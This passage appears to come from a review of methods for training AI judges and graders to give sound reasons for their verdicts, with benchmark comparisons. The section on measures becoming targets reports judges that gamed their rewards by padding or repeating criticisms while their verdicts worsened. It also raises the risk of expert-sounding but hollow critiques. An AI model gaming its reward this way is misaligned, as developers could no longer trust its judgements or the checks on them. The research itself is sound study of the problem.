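On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores it gave the proofs remained as accurate as before. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem or the improvement. But the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that the grader had been trained to get high ratings from, so some of the rise may reflect analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly but a mathematician would not find convincing.

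Shao and colleagues offer some outside support. In their last two rounds of training, the grader and meta-verifier labelled new proofs without human help, and the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. Mathematicians who assessed the finished system's proofs also judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but this result doesn't show how much meta-verification contributed.

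Meta-verification checks the flaws a grader reports, not the ones it misses. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses a similar check to create training examples, and its prompt excludes anything the grader considered correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also covers missed flaws by giving the checking model a list of the errors human experts found in each proof, so experts must review every proof. The benchmark uses the same prompt to test graders and to reward them in training, so a grader trained this way needs a different test.

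### Other ways to reward a critique

Several research teams published related methods in 2026. In one, Lai and colleagues give a judge a score of 1 only if its verdict is right and its rationale includes the decisive factors in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen3-14B, the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons was 29.2 per cent after this training, compared with 46.9 per cent after training on verdicts alone. Different models checked the rationales in training and testing, but the one used in testing, Gemini 3 Pro, had also written the reference explanations for both.

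Wang, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the reward for a correct verdict if the critique's main arguments overlap enough with a human's. Few datasets include human critiques, so they train another model to predict the bonus for the remaining cases. Simply leaving the bonus out of those cases gave worse results than never using it. Across seven benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4 per cent, against 61.6 per cent for one trained without the bonus. (Their paper gives 64.8, which doesn't match its own seven scores.)

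Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, have one model write a checklist for each pair of responses and another mark whether the judge's critique covers each point correctly (m), omits it (u) or gets it wrong (e). The critique's score is

2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

This reward, unlike MetaJudge's, penalises errors more than omissions. On a four-point checklist, three correct points and one omission score 0.86, while three correct points and one error score 0.75. But the reward covers only errors about points on the checklist, so a judge can still invent an unrelated fault without being penalised.

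Chen and colleagues address a different risk, that a judge may pick a winner first and then make every comparison favour it. They divide judging into criteria, comparisons and a verdict, and train a separate model to compare the responses on one criterion at a time without seeing the judge's verdict. They reward the judge when its comparisons agree with the separate model's, so a judge that adjusts its comparisons to suit its verdict will lose reward whenever the two disagree.

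### When the measure becomes the target

A measure of good reasons may stop working once judges are trained to score well on it, just as medical students could raise their script concordance scores by avoiding extreme answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues saw this happen twice. When they rewarded a judge for the share of human criticisms it recovered, it produced far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse even as its reward rose. They then switched to a measure that also penalised criticisms that matched none of the human ones. After long training, the judge began to repeat the same criticism, which raised its reward for reasons while its verdicts got worse, so the researchers had to add a check for repetition.

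They could spot these tricks because the output looked strange and other scores fell. A judge that had only learned to write like an expert would be harder to catch, a risk that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes.

MetaJudge's results are open to this doubt. The researchers used one model to score reasons during training and another for the final test, but both applied the same measure to comments from the same dataset. The checklists also contain only specific faults, so training a judge to match them discourages praise of the winner, even if the judge compares the responses no more carefully than before. Under the combined reward, one-sided praise fell from 18 per cent of reasons before any training to 0.05 per cent. A drop this large suggests that the judge had at least learned what kind of reason the checklists contain.

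The creative-writing cases are a better test because different people annotated them. On these cases, the combined reward raised rationale consistency only from 0.239 to 0.253, or 1.4 points, compared with 12.1 points on HelpSteer3 cases. With just 207 cases, that gain could easily be chance. Both the subject and the annotators changed, so it isn't clear which limited the gain. Still, the judge scored 8.5 points higher than the one trained on verdicts alone. The evidence that rewarding reasons prevents a decline is therefore stronger than the evidence that it teaches a judge to reason better in a new subject.

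### Evidence from outside the measure

The gains on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are evidence that training did more than teach the judge to write like an expert, because that alone should not have improved its verdicts. But the judge may have learned to choose better without relying on the reasons it writes.

Li and colleagues did not find such gains when they applied MetaJudge's reward to two other models. Across seven benchmarks, the judges trained with this reward averaged 65.9 and 66.6 per cent, while their counterparts trained on verdicts alone averaged 65.9 and 67.4 per cent. Using the larger judge to train language models did not produce better models than using its verdict-only counterpart. MetaJudge's reward could use only the 12,000 training pairs that had human comments, while the verdict-only judges learned from all 60,000. The comparison therefore shows what a developer with this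 data could expect, but it doesn't show which reward would work better on the same cases.

A judge's effect on the models it trains is harder to fake, especially on tasks with checkable answers. Lai and colleagues used their judges to train Qwen3-8B and tested it on two mathematics competitions, a science exam and a coding benchmark. Averaged over these four tests, it scored 64.2 before this training and the following afterwards:

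| How the judge was trained | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| On verdicts | 59.5 | 61.9 |
| On verdicts and reasons | 62.5 | 63.4 |

Rewarding judges for their reasons avoided most of the damage that judges trained only on verdicts did to the model's performance, but no judge raised the model above its starting point on these tests. The clear improvements came on benchmarks of general conversation, where language models score the answers and may give high scores to the same kinds of answers as the judge.

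Lai and colleagues also report that judges which were more often right for the right reasons trained better models. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. Much of this difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B, because the model trained with it collapsed. Among the other six judges, the correlations are 0.90 for being right for the right reasons and 0.81 for accuracy alone.

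Editing experiments test whether a critique contains useful information. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of responses and a judge's critique, and told it to write a new response, changing only what the critique called for. On 164 programming problems, 87.2 per cent of the edited programs worked when the judge had been trained on human critiques, against 82.3 per cent when it had been trained on verdicts alone. The editor may have fixed some errors on its own, but it could have done so with critiques from either judge, and vague but expert-sounding criticism would not have helped it more.

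Developers can also base a reward on such edits. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) includes a version in which a model that never sees the critique compares the revised response with the original. The critique earns 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse, so fluent wording alone can't earn the full reward. But once developers train on this reward, improvement after editing is no longer an independent test of the critique.

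None of this shows that the judge used its reasons to reach its verdict. An auditor could test this by running a cue swap before and after training. Suppose that moving an "expert" label changes 30 verdicts in 100 before training. If the judge has learned to base its verdicts on the reasons it writes, the label should change fewer verdicts afterwards. If it has only learned to write better reasons, the label will still change about 30, each with a specific, expert-sounding rationale.

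RM-Bench already supplies part of such a test. It presents the better and the worse response in three styles, from concise text to detailed text with headings and lists, and compares every combination. A judge that follows formatting loses marks whenever the worse response is better formatted. The judges trained on reasons gained 2 to 3 points overall, but Wang and colleagues' published scores average over all combinations. Separate scores for pairs in which the worse response is better formatted would show whether the judges had become less dependent on style.
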